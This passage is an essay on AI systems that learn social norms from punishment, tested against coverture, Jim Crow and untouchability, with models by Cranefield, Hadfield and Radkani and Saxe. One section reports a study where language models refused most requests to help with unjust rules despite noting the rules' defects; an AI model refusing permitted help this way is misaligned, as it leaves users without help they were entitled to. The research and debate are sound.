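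In the odds formula, each contract that a wife signed without sanction would have counted as evidence against the candidate norm "wives may not sign contracts." With starting odds of 1 to 100 and the settings used for the Montgomery buses, each such contract multiplies the odds by 0.6. After ten contracts, the odds are about 1 to 16,500, and the learner is almost certain that wives may sign contracts. In one sense it would be right, since no law forbade them to. But a wife who relied on that conclusion couldn't have held anyone to what they had promised her.

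Changing the settings would not be enough, because the learners described so far have hypotheses only about prohibitions and obligations, and a wife's legal incapacity is neither. To find it, a machine would need hypotheses about which acts have legal effect, and data on what happened when a bargain went wrong. It could then have learned that courts enforced leases against widows and single women but not against wives.

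### Mistaking the law for a lack of ability

A landlord who knew the law would have asked for the husband's signature. A learner that saw many landlords do this might have concluded that wives could not be trusted with money or did not understand contracts. Property records would have strengthened that impression. Before the American Revolution, women accounted for less than a tenth of the estates that courts inventoried after a death and less than a twentieth of the wealth in them. *The Narrowing of the Gender Wealth Gap across the Nineteenth-Century United States* (McDevitt and Irwin, 2017) cites these figures from earlier research.

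Mistaking the effects of coverture for a fact about women would have been worse than missing the rule altogether, because the mistake would have outlasted the law. A bank that used such a machine could have kept refusing to lend to wives after the legislature had given them the power to borrow.

Following the same women through their lives would have corrected the mistake. A widow could again make a will, buy and sell property and sue, and it is hard to believe that her husband's death had given her the mental ability to do so. Coverture was a status rule that depended on both sex and marriage, so a learner that recorded only sex would have lost this evidence, just as one that ignored race could not have found the rule on the buses.

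The same method could have gone wrong at the start of a marriage, because a woman lost her personal property immediately after her wedding. If the learner had treated that loss as a sanction, Savarimuthu's algorithm would have proposed a norm against women marrying. Wealthy widows in Petersburg, Virginia, generally did not remarry, which the learner might have taken as support for that norm.

People's efforts to avoid coverture were better evidence of what it was than punishments were. McDevitt and Irwin cite research by the economist Mary Beth Combs on the English act of 1870, which let newly married wives keep various kinds of personal property. Wives then held more of their wealth as personal property and less as land. Before the act, land had been safer because a husband could not sell it without his wife's consent. A learner that asked why women's choices had changed could have inferred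 the old rule without seeing anyone punished.

### Penalties for leaving

Wives did face sanctions if they left their husbands. In England, either spouse could sue for restitution of conjugal rights, which meant asking a court to order the other to come home. Until 1884 the court could imprison anyone who disobeyed. A learner could have inferred from these cases a rule against leaving a marriage, and the rule would have looked impartial because wives could sue too. The rule would not have applied in New York, where the Court of Chancery declared in 1839 that no court in the state could compel a wife to return, even without a good reason for staying away.

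The loss of her children was a more effective threat. Norton married in 1827 and had three sons. In 1835, while she was pregnant again, her husband beat her so badly that she miscarried, according to The Victorian Web. She left him for good in 1836. He refused to let her see the boys, tried to take her earnings from writing, and sued Lord Melbourne, the prime minister, for seducing her (Open University, *World changing women*). The jury rejected his claim without hearing any defence witnesses, but the details of the trial had already destroyed her reputation. Norton wrote in *English Laws for Women in the Nineteenth Century* (1854) that the law had treated her as "non-existent" except for the purpose of suffering.

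A learner could not easily have worked out what Norton was suffering for. Society shunned her for adultery, although a jury had not believed the accusation. She lost her sons because she had left her husband, but no statute made this the penalty for leaving. Every married father had the right to his children and could use it for any purpose. Norton thought her husband used it to keep power over her. Jane Austen's World's *Caroline Norton and a Woman's Legal Rights* (2010) quotes her describing the boys as "hostages".

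Most fathers granted separated mothers custody or access, according to *Custody of Infants Act 1839* in COVE, an online collection on Victorian literature and history. An AI that learned from punishment would therefore have seen many separated mothers who kept contact with their children and concluded that leaving was fairly safe. It would have missed the wives who stayed because they could not be sure what their own husbands would do. Other women avoided losing their children by leaving the country. Henrietta Greenhill, for example, fled to France with her three daughters to escape British law, according to a book summary from the Office of Justice Programs.

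Norton's pamphlets helped bring about the act of 1839, which let a separated mother petition for custody of children under seven and for access to older ones. The act did not help Norton, because her sons were in Scotland, where it did not apply. According to Illustrated Women in History, George Norton relented only after one of the boys had died. In 1840 a New York judge held that a father who chose to assert his right had "the better title" to his children (New York Supreme Court's *Mercein v. People ex rel. Barry*).

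### What husbands could do unpunished

A machine that learns what is wrong from what people punish will tend to treat whatever goes unpunished as allowed, much as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do. Under coverture, this assumption would have favoured husbands who used violence.

Edmund Jackson married Emily Hall in 1887 and left almost at once for New Zealand. When he returned, she refused to live with him. He obtained a restitution order in July 1889, according to a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, but by then the courts could no longer imprison her for ignoring it. On 8 March 1891 he seized her as she left church in Clitheroe, Lancashire, and shut her up in a house in Blackburn, where six men guarded her. Victorian Calendar's *The Clitheroe Abduction* (2011) reports that the police left after Jackson showed them the order, and that a crowd, mostly on his side, jeered at his wife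 when she appeared weeping at a window.

A learner watching from the street would have had strong evidence that a husband was free to do this. The lack of punishment is usually weak evidence that an act is allowed, because perhaps nobody noticed it, but here the police had noticed and left. The only disapproval the learner could see was of the prisoner. The Spectator's *One hundred years ago* records that the first judge to hear the case also decided that Jackson was within his rights.

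The Court of Appeal freed Mrs Jackson on 19 March 1891. Her husband had claimed that he could keep her "not imprisoned, but confined" until she agreed to live with him (Sutton, *R v Jackson (1891)*, 2017). The judges held that no English subject had a right to imprison another, even his wife. One of them, Lord Esher, told the House of Lords that counsel had also claimed a right to beat a disobedient wife with a stick no bigger than the husband's thumb (Hansard, 1891). The court called the old statements about beating wives "quaint and absurd" (Bibbings, *Jackson (1891)*).

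Emily Jackson's family had used habeas corpus, which frees a prisoner but does not punish the jailer. A learner that counted only sanctions would have recorded the abduction as one more unpunished act, even though the court had just declared it unlawful. To avoid this mistake, it would have had to detect that the court had undone what the husband did. Some magistrates reportedly also misread the case and said they would no longer make orders protecting married women. The Lord Chancellor replied that this reading seemed "almost perverse".

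English law took another century to reject a husband's supposed right to force his wife to have sex. In a book published in 1736, the judge Matthew Hale had written that a man could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent she could not take back. No reported case examined the claim for more than 150 years, as Lord Keith observed in the House of Lords' *R v R* (1991), but lawyers generally accepted it as the law.

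In November 1989, three weeks after his wife had left him, the man in that case forced his way into her parents' house and tried to rape her, squeezing her neck with both hands. The trial judge ruled that she had withdrawn her consent by leaving, and sentenced him to three years in prison for attempted rape. The House of Lords went further and held, in words quoted in *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W*, that the exemption for husbands "forms no part" of English law.

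Before then, a learner that found no convictions would have been right to predict that a husband would escape punishment. It would have been wrong to infer that wives did not mind. Hale made a similar mistake by finding consent where a wife's refusal had no legal effect. Most of these assaults also took place in private homes, so, as with sex between men, the learner would have known of few of them.

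Suppose it had nevertheless recorded 1,000 rapes within marriage, all unpunished, before the law changed. At the earlier settings, it would have needed 138 convictions just to return the odds of a rule against marital rape to their starting value, while a human lawyer could have learned of the change by reading one judgment.

### Ways round the doctrine

Families with money could avoid part of coverture by placing property in a separate estate for a wife's benefit, out of reach of her husband and his creditors. The Court of Chancery allowed this under equity, a branch of English law separate from the common law. A custom of the City of London also let a wife run a business as if she were single, and Pennsylvania gave the wives of absent sailors a similar right in 1718.

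Historians disagree about how much difference separate estates made. Beard (1946), in *Woman as a Force in History*, complained that law students could learn law from Blackstone's readable pages and neglect the provisions of equity that qualified what he wrote. A machine trained on the same textbooks would have missed those provisions too. But setting up a separate estate required lawyers and property worth protecting, so it did little for a wife whose husband collected her wages.

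Even the common-law ban on wives' wills was looser in some periods than textbooks suggest. *Married Women's Property*, a study of medieval wills, found that 35 of 195 notes of probate from the Archdeaconry of Buckingham between 1483 and 1497 concerned married women. The court books held the full text of only two of these women's wills, probably because executors did not want to pay for copying unless the property was substantial. A learner that read only the copied wills would have concluded that married women very rarely made them.

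The historian Carole Shammas argued in 1994 that the married women's property acts transformed women's wealth. Women's share of inventoried estates rose from 16.5% in 1790–1801 to 37.8% in 1891–93 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and from 16% in 1829–31 to 43% in 1889–91 in Massachusetts. By the end of the century, women across the country held perhaps a quarter of the wealth in such records. Pennsylvania had passed its act in 1848 and Massachusetts in 1855, so the acts seemed a natural explanation.

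McDevitt and Irwin filled in the years between and found that much of the rise had come before the acts.

| Women's share of | Early | Around the time of the act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates in probate, Chester County, Pennsylvania (act of 1848) | 10% (1714–49) | 29% (1840–48) | 43% (1900–09) |
| Estates in probate, Worcester County, Massachusetts (act of 1855) | 5% (1731–54) | 25% (1851–55) | 38% (1878–81) |
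| Wills, Dutchess County, New York (act of 1848) | 9% (1751–95) | 23% (1839–46) | 41% (1877–81) |

In Petersburg, women wrote 44% of wills in the two decades before the Civil War, although Virginia had no married women's property act until 1877. The acts may still have contributed to the later gains. In Worcester County, women's annual share of inventoried wealth ranged from 13% to 23% in 1859–1861 and from 24% to 28% in 1889–1891. Shammas also pointed out that the acts were not retroactive, so their main effect on probate records would come only when women who had married under them began to die.

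Most of the women behind the early rise were probably widows or had never married, so the rise isn't proof that wives were ignoring coverture. McDevitt and Irwin checked a random sample of 40 women in Worcester's probate records from the 1840s and could identify only two as wives. The figures show that women could hold property when the law let them, and the shortage of wives is a sign of coverture that an AI that learned from punishment would have missed.

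That pattern lasted for decades after the reform. In Fredericksburg, Virginia, McDevitt and Irwin found only two wills by married women in each of the last three decades of the nineteenth century, and nine in the 1910s. A learner that inferred the law from wills would have concluded that the old incapacity was still in force a generation after the legislature ended it.

### Wrong about the husbands

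A learner that relied on punishment would have been worse at identifying which rules were in force under coverture than in any of the other three cases. It could have found the rule against leaving a husband, at least in England before 1884, and predicted fairly well what husbands would get away with. But it would have missed the main rules of coverture, which decided who owned a wife's wages and whether her signature counted. More court records of the same kind would not have helped unless the designer had also given the learner a way to represent acts as legally void.

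The AI would have had poor and conflicting evidence about whether people approved of coverture. The crowd at Blackburn took the husband's side, and in 1849 a Richmond newspaper denounced a proposal to protect wives' property as "this touch of Red Republicanism". But in 1856 Elizabeth Barrett Browning and other well-known women signed a petition to Parliament to reform the property law (Archival Gossip's *Petition "To the Laws of Property as They Affect Women* lists several of them). Fathers who paid for separate estates wanted to keep at least their own daughters' property from sons-in-law, though they may have cared more about creditors than about wives' rights. Most people left no record, and a wife who handed over her wages each week might have thought the arrangement fair or had no choice.

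Reform is not clear evidence that moral views had changed either. The economists Geddes and Lueck found that states were more likely to expand women's rights if they had more city dwellers, more wealth per head and more girls in school. Some early acts seem to have aimed mainly at protecting families from a husband's creditors. Looking abroad would not have settled the matter for the learner, since many other societies also made wives legally subordinate.

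The learner would have been badly wrong about a husband who locked his wife in a house or forced her to have sex. Because he went unpunished, it would have concluded that he had done nothing wrong. This error differs from the ones it would have made about buses, sex between men and the water at Mahad, where people punished acts that harmed nobody. It would have been correct that a wife did nothing wrong by signing a lease, since nobody punished her for it. Condorcet in 1790 and John Stuart Mill in 1869 condemned women's subordination by reasoning from principle, without waiting for anyone to punish the men who benefited from it.

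## Would it have been enough to record the rules without endorsing them?

In all four cases, the learner's worst mistake would have been to conclude that an act was wrong because people punished it, or acceptable because nobody did. The simplest safeguard is to have the learner store each rule as a fact about what happens to people, such as "in Montgomery in 1955, police are likely to arrest a Black passenger who refuses to give up a seat", and infer nothing from it about right and wrong.

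Recording rules without endorsing them would take little redesign. Cranefield and colleagues' formula already calculates only whether a rule exists. Endorsement comes later, when a designer adds a penalty for breaking any rule the machine has inferred, as Oldenburg and Tan did, or when someone treats the machine's list of rules as a list of what is wrong.

### Hart's two points of view

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished between external and internal points of view on a group's rules. Someone who takes the external view observes the rules without accepting them, while someone who takes the internal view accepts them, follows them as standards and criticises others for breaking them. An observer who recorded only behaviour would treat a red traffic light as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Most drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and to be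 annoyed with anyone who doesn't.

An observer can also report that drivers see the light this way without sharing their view. With this safeguard, a machine could therefore record people's attitudes as well as arrests. For example, it could store the factual claim "Most white residents of this town think the seating rule is right" without agreeing that the rule is right.

Hart also described members of a group who reject its rules and pay attention to them only to avoid the consequences of breaking them. Such a person says "I was obliged to" rather than "I had an obligation to". Many Black passengers in Montgomery and many gay men in London were in this position. The safeguard would put a machine in a similar position, except that it would have no reason to fear arrest or a beating.

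But accepting a rule, in Hart's sense, doesn't require believing that it is morally right. People may accept a rule out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. A Montgomery conductor could order passengers to the back because it was his job, whatever he thought of segregation. A machine could do the same without breaching the safeguard.

### Why a machine needs to know the rules

A machine that didn't know about unjust rules could get people hurt. A Black traveller new to Birmingham needed to know where he could eat without being arrested, and telling him only what the rules ought to be would have put him in danger.

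Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology, has made a more general case for learning which rules are in force. In a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, she imagined a visitor from Venus who wants to know what people on Earth consider OK. Written rules would not be enough, because no rule can cover every situation. If the visitor saw many drivers run a red light late at night when there was no traffic, it might conclude that this was OK. Hadfield regards values as equilibria, stable patterns that emerge as people respond to one another. Because these patterns keep changing, designers can't simply write them into a machine.

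*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls for models that predict how a whole system of rules and enforcement works, which is compatible with the safeguard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) goes beyond recording and calls for robots that can assign negative weight to actions the community would punish. In a segregated town, that would have given a robot a reason of its own to avoid breaking the colour line.

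*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent that learns which institution's rulings it must follow to avoid sanctions, and learns to disobey institutions the community does not back. An institution has authority in this setup simply because the community punishes people who ignore it. At Mahad in 1926, such an agent might well have ignored the town council, which had opened the tank, and followed the higher-caste residents who would attack anyone drinking from it.

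Today's language models would also struggle to keep the record accurate. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer model in a group of models discussing difficult exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with members who followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, and replied "No response" to anyone else. The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

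Newcomers that could only look back at past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Those given a component to work out what the group required did much better, but they also copied individual members' habits, which nobody enforced. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. In nearly all the versions tested, the newcomer's accuracy and its success at following the real rule fell steeply. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate what they see without working out which behaviour is enforced. In Montgomery, a model with this weakness might have listed local manners alongside the seating rule without indicating which could lead to arrest.

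### Two people who learned the rules and rejected them

People can learn rules from punishment without accepting them. In *The Ethics of Living Jim Crow* (1937), the novelist Richard Wright describes how he learned the rules of the segregated South, where he grew up. When he was a small boy in Arkansas, his gang threw cinders at some white boys, who threw back broken bottles. One bottle cut him so badly that he needed three stitches. He waited for his mother to come home from work, sure that he had suffered a grave injustice. She beat him until he had a fever, told him never to fight white people again, and said the boys had been right to hit him. She also told him to thank God that they hadn't killed him.

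A norm learner would have been right to treat this beating as evidence of a rule. It might also have concluded that the boy's mother approved of the rule, since she enforced it so harshly. But she had reason to fear for his life, and the family depended on her job in a white household's kitchen.

At an optical company in Mississippi, Wright asked two white workers to teach him the trade, as his employer had promised they would. They turned hostile and later accused him of leaving out "Mr." before one man's name. If he denied it, he would be calling the other man a liar. They hit him, threatened him with a steel bar and drove him out. Savarimuthu's algorithm would have proposed a norm about saying "Mr." from the accusation and the attack, but missed the rule he had actually broken, that Black workers must not learn a white man's trade.

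Wright learned the rules in detail. In Memphis he could list the subjects that white colleagues did not like to discuss with a Black man, among them Abraham Lincoln, the Civil War and the entire northern United States. Once he rode in a lift with his hat on because his arms were full of parcels, and a white man took the hat off and placed it on top of them. Thanking the man would have implied that he had done Wright a personal service, and Wright had seen Black men struck for implying that. The expected response was a sidelong grin, which Wright found distasteful. He avoided both the thanks and the grin by pretending that the parcels were slipping.

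An observer would have seen little of what Wright thought. In a hotel where he worked, a white watchman slapped a Black maid on the buttock, then drew a gun and made Wright say he liked it. Wright says the staff were all smiles, and that "it would have been impossible for a stranger to detect anything."

Ambedkar's *Waiting for a Visa*, written in the 1930s, shows that a child who knows a rule may not at first ask whether it is right. At school he had to sit apart on his own piece of sacking and could not touch the water tap. If the attendant who opened it for him was away, he went without water. He knew these rules well, but he writes that untouchability was then "a matter of course" to him.

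That changed when he was nine. He and some young relatives set out by train, in new clothes, to visit his father. The stationmaster took them for Brahmins and felt sorry for them when nobody came to meet them. Then Ambedkar said that they were Mahars, an untouchable caste, and the man was visibly repelled. At first no cart driver would take them, even for double the fare. One finally agreed to walk beside his cart while the children drove it, but after a few miles he took the reins himself. They had plenty of food but went to sleep hungry because they could get no water. Ambedkar writes that the shock made him think about untouchability.

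### What they had that the algorithm lacks

Wright was angry about the bottles because broken glass left a person cut and bleeding, while a cinder could at worst leave a bruise. He could make that judgment before his mother taught him the rule, and her beating didn't change it. The odds formula has no term for harm, so it could not represent this comparison.

Ambedkar could also compare India with societies that had no rule of untouchability. During five years in America and Europe, he had lost any awareness of being an untouchable. When he returned to India to work in Baroda, no Hindu hotel would take him, so he stayed under an assumed name at an inn reserved for Parsis, who are Zoroastrians. On the eleventh day, a dozen men with sticks ordered him out. A machine with data from several societies could make the same comparison, but it would learn only that rules differ, not which of them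 are unjust.

Ambedkar could also challenge people's reasons. In 1934 he and his companions washed with water from a tank at Daulatabad, and a crowd of Muslims accused them of polluting it. One young man kept saying that everyone must conform to his religion. Ambedkar asked whether the man's own religion taught this, and whether he would refuse the water to an untouchable who became a Muslim. Nobody answered. The questions worked because they pointed to a conflict between the rule and something the crowd claimed to believe. A machine that stored only acts and penalties could not have asked them, because it would have had no record of what the enforcers believed.

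Wright and Ambedkar wrote as adults with political aims, and may have remembered events as more clear-cut than they were. Two gifted writers also can't show how common their response was. But they show that a person can learn the rules without endorsing them, and Wright believed that the state had worked to prevent this. In a passage quoted by International Socialist Review, he recalls becoming aware of what the Jim Crow laws had been passed to keep out of his consciousness.

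Both men also judged the rules unjust, whereas a machine with this safeguard would only record them, without judging whether the men who beat Wright were right to do so.

### A court ruling that changed one belief and not another

Ordinary people can also keep their own opinions apart from their estimate of what others think. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around June 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, participants thought public support for same-sex marriage had grown, but their own attitudes did not change. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), this held regardless of political ideology. A ruling is not a punishment, but the participants inferred other people's approval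 from an official act, as a norm learner does.

Other evidence suggests that the two beliefs are not fully independent. In an experiment before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that the Court would probably rule in favour. This shifted their beliefs about public support and also made their own attitudes more favourable. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell after same-sex marriage became legal, and fell more sharply in states that had passed the law themselves. So opinions may follow the law, perhaps over a longer period than the five surveys covered.

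People's beliefs about what others approve of can guide their behaviour even when their private opinions stay the same. Similarly, a machine may act on a rule it has no opinion about.

### Someone still has to seat the passengers

In Montgomery in 1955, this safeguard would have worked fairly well for a norm learner whose job was to advise travellers. The learner could have told a Black passenger which seats might lead to arrest, and left her to decide whether to take the risk.

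An AI running a bus would have had to seat people somewhere. If it had followed every rule in force, it would have sent Black passengers to the back, and it would have made no difference to them that the AI didn't think they belonged there. Ignoring every rule on its list wouldn't have been a solution, because the list also included rules against theft and assault. To do better, the AI would have had to choose which rules to follow, and a record of punishments gives it no grounds for choosing. It would have needed another source, such as a list of human rights or a person with authority over it. In Montgomery, that person would have worked for the bus company, which the ordinance required to segregate.

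The machine might also have enforced the rules more thoroughly than people did. Mobile's streetcar company had let Black passengers sit where they pleased, and the English police rarely learned of private acts between men. A machine that reported every violation it detected would have ended much of this leniency without disapproving of anyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that apply a rule against slurs so strictly that they ban members of minorities who have reclaimed the words.

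### Recognising a bad rule and refusing anyway

Current language models provide some evidence of what a machine does once it notices that a rule is defective. They are not strictly norm learners, because they learn mostly from text and their developers' training, not from watching people get punished. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models respond when a user asks for help breaking a rule.

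The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests and filtered them with automated checks. About a sixth of the requests were controls, in which the rule was just and the model being tested should refuse. In the rest, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was unjust or absurd in itself, was unfairly applied, or was sound but open to a justified exception. One user, for example, was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another model classified the answers.

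The models refused 75.4% of the requests that involved a defective rule or a justified exception (14,650 of 19,430 responses). These refusals include answers that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but not the help requested. The models did distinguish somewhat between good and bad rules, since they helped with 24.6% of these requests and only 4.2% of the controls. Grok 4, the most permissive model, helped with 58% of these requests but also a third of the controls, so it was less cautious in general and not clearly better at judging rules.

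The models' responses to the non-control requests included a discussion of whether the rule deserved to be obeyed 57.5% of the time, but so did more than half of the refusals. The models could often identify what might be wrong with a rule, but this did not lead them to help. A machine that stored a rule's defects alongside its penalties might also recognize the defects and still refuse.

Human reviewers found that the AI judge gave models too much credit for engaging with a rule's defects, so the 57.5% may be too high. Some refusals may have been reasonable, because a separate check flagged 57.4% of the non-control requests as needing information that could be dangerous in itself. That check may have flagged too many, but the models still refused 59.6% of the requests it passed as safe. The test covered only obvious injustices, not disputed ones.

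The category of justified exceptions is also questionable. One of its defining examples is a driver who speeds past a school because he is late for work, which most people would not excuse. The models helped least often in this category (22.7%), and in some of these cases they may have been right not to help. They also had only the user's account to go on. The facts are settled in a written test case, but a real user may leave out whatever makes the rule look reasonable, which gives designers some reason to prefer caution.

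### A learner that adds to its own evidence

A machine that complies with a rule also changes the evidence that it and other machines learn from. Suppose Montgomery repeals its seating rule, and passengers who choose freely are equally likely to sit in front or at the back. With the settings used earlier, each Black passenger at the back multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.7, and each one who sits in front undisturbed multiplies them by 0.18. Ten such passengers, five in each part of the bus, would cut the odds by a factor of about 370, so the learner's estimate would soon reflect the repeal.

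Suppose the learner advises these passengers and still tells them to sit at the back. If six in ten follow its advice and the others split evenly, eight in ten sit at the back. The learner's odds in favor of the rule then more than double with every ten passengers, although nobody has been punished since the repeal. If more than about 53% of passengers follow the advice, the learner becomes ever more certain of a rule that no longer exists, because it counts the effect of its own advice as independent evidence.

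Researchers found a similar loop in predictive policing, the use of software to decide where to send patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran one such algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have kept sending officers to largely Black and poor areas where the police had already recorded many drug offences, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically that a small difference between two areas can end with nearly all patrols going to one. To prevent this, they gave less weight to crimes discovered where the software often sent officers.

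A norm learner could use the same remedy by giving less weight to passengers who had followed its advice. But it would also have to identify people who sat at the back because they saw those passengers do so, which is much harder.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this kind of loop between language models and their users. In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of people all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes measurements and also consults the AI, which has learned from what everyone believes. People treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions again when the AI repeats them. If N is the total number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, then the group is certain to settle on a false answer whenever

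(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1. A large population does not guarantee this result, Qiu and colleagues point out, because people may give less weight to others' opinions in larger groups. They also simulated 100 people with a small language model. On one topic, the simulated people began in two opposed camps and held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds of consulting a shared adviser. The evidence from real use is mixed. The range of ideas in users' messages to GPT models narrowed after some new versions came out but widened in other cases.

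Unlike the quantity in this model, which stays the same whatever people believe about it, a norm depends partly on what people expect of one another. If passengers keep sitting at the back because a machine tells them to, drivers may come to expect it and object when someone sits in front. The rule would then be in force again, even though no one had decided to restore it.

### Always behind the reformers

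A learner that drops a rule once sanctions stop would be less likely to retain a repealed rule, but it could not anticipate a reform. It would have listed sex between men as a punishable act in England until some time after 1967, and that would have been an accurate record of enforcement.

Accurate records can also help reformers. The 1932 inquiry into wells in Nasik district showed how little the legislature's resolution had achieved. A machine could have kept similar records up to date for every district in India, and campaigners could have used them to choose where to act.

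The same list causes difficulty when people or machines use it to decide how to behave. At Mahad, advice to walk past the tank would have kept a thirsty visitor safe. It would also have kept the tank closed in practice, since nobody openly challenged the rule until Ambedkar and his followers went there and drank.

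## Could it have worked out that the punishers were unjust?

Wright noticed as a boy that a punishment also reveals something about the person who inflicts it. A machine that only records rules misses this. An arrest on a Montgomery bus might mean that the passenger had done something wrong, or that the officer was hostile to Black people. A machine that uses joint inference weighs both explanations by estimating how wrong the act is and what motives the punisher has at the same time.

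Most norm learners consider only the act. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for norm learning, treats public sanctions as direct evidence of what a community forbids. This suits the benchmark because its norms are deliberately arbitrary. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly describes a sanction as a signal, to everyone who sees or hears about it, of what is normative. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) calls this kind of assumption naive, because many sanctions stem from error, blind revenge or strategic retaliation. Cranefield and colleagues' formula can treat such sanctions only as random noise.

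### Working backwards from a punishment

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) proposed that observers of a punishment imagine how an authority with certain motives would respond to an act of a certain wrongness. The observers then look for the combination of motives and wrongness that best explains the response they saw.

In the model, the authority chooses among several responses, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. Each response r has a total utility for the authority:

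U_total(r) = α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(r) + α_target × U_target(r)

U_target(r) is the effect on the person who did the act, and it is more negative the more the punishment hurts. The weight α_target is how much the authority cares about that person. If α_target is negative, the authority wants to cause harm. U_justice(r) measures how proportionate the response is, and α_justice is how much the authority cares about proportion. The constant α₀ scales this motive relative to the other.

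Proportion depends on harshness:

harshness(r) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(r)

The constants η_w and η_t come from participants' ratings of how harsh various punishments were. A punishment seems less harsh if the act was worse, so η_w has to be negative. Harshness is zero when the punishment fits the act, negative when it is too lenient, and positive when it is too harsh. U_justice(r) equals harshness(r) when harshness is zero or negative, and −γ × harshness(r) when it is positive, so it is highest for a fitting punishment and falls as the punishment becomes more lenient or more harsh. γ sets how much excess severity matters compared with excess leniency.

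The authority usually picks the response with the highest utility, but not always. A softmax rule gives the probability of each response:

P(r | wrongness, α, U_target) ∝ exp(β × U_total(r))

Here α stands for both motives, α_justice and α_target, and β for how consistently the authority picks the best option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need scaling to add up to one. The observer then inverts the rule with Bayes' theorem:

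P(wrongness, α | r, U_target) ∝ P(r | wrongness, α, U_target) × P(wrongness, α)

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believed about the act and the authority before seeing the response.

An invented example illustrates the information available to the inversion. Doing nothing has a U_target of 0, a mild punishment −0.5 and a harsh one −1. A harmless act has a wrongness of 0 and a serious one 1. α₀, γ and η_t are all 1, η_w is −1 and β is 5. The just authority has an α_justice of 1 and an α_target of 0, while the hostile authority has an α_justice of 0.1 and an α_target of −0.5.

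| Authority and act | Does nothing | Punishes mildly | Punishes harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just authority, harmless act | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| Just authority, serious act | under 1% | 8% | 92% |
| Hostile authority, harmless act | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Hostile authority, serious act | 4% | 18% | 79% |

The just authority is about 148 times as likely to punish a serious act harshly as a harmless one, so its harsh punishments are very good evidence that an act is serious. The hostile authority is only about 1.2 times as likely to do so, so an observer learns almost nothing about the act from its harsh punishments.

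### What people inferred about imaginary villages

Radkani and Saxe tested the model on 100 adults in the United States, who each read five stories set in imaginary societies. The acts and penalties were unfamiliar, so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. Each story gave information about either the authority or the act. Participants rated how wrong the act was on a seven-point scale, then again after learning of each possible response.

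When the story presented the authority as legitimate, meaning motivated by justice, participants judged punished acts 1.7 points more wrong than unpunished ones. When it presented the authority as illegitimate, the gap shrank to about 0.8 points, and participants were much more likely to say they didn't know. Participants who already believed the act was harmless mostly kept that belief after seeing a punishment. Instead, they rated an authority that punished a harmless act more than a point lower on concern for justice than one that did nothing.

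In a later, larger project, *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) ran three preregistered studies with 1,254 participants in total, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. They also added the term α₁ × α_self × U_self(r) to the authority's utility. U_self(r) is how much a response benefits or harms the authority, α_self is how selfish the authority is, and α₁ is another scaling constant.

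One of these studies varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person it caught. Participants learned more about the act when the authority punished an ally or let a competitor go unpunished, since a biased authority would be expected to do the opposite. This effect was only marginal when participants already believed the authority was just. With its settings fixed by the first study, the model predicted changes in participants' beliefs about wrongness in the other two studies with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.70 for a simpler model based only on how much the punishment hurt.

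In a further experiment, Radkani and colleagues told one group that an invented act called "daxing" was harmful and another group that it was harmless. Both groups then read that the same authority had harshly punished people for daxing on four consecutive days. Afterwards, the groups still differed by two points on how wrong daxing was. They also now differed by 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice, though neither group had started with a firm view of that. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe said that shared evidence need not produce shared beliefs "even if everybody is behaving rationally".

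Existing attitudes could have a similar effect. Participants who scored higher on an authoritarianism scale judged the authority more just and the act more wrong before seeing any response. When the researchers simulated four more harsh punishments of a mildly wrong act, the disagreement between people with high and low scores persisted or grew.

These experiments measured what people in one country believe about made-up villages. They show that joint inference accurately describes how people reason about punishment, but they don't show whether it leads people to the truth. Radkani and colleagues state that the beliefs in the model need not be true.

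### The prior does the work

A smaller invented example has only two kinds of authority. An impartial one punishes 80% of wrong acts and 5% of harmless ones. A hostile one punishes the people it dislikes 80% of the time, whether or not they did anything wrong. Suppose a learner thinks it 50% likely that an act is wrong and 10% likely that the authority is hostile, then sees the act punished once. The probability that the act is wrong and is punished is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that it is harmless and is punished is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.0625. The learner's belief that the act is wrong therefore rises to 0.4 / 0.4625, or about 86%.

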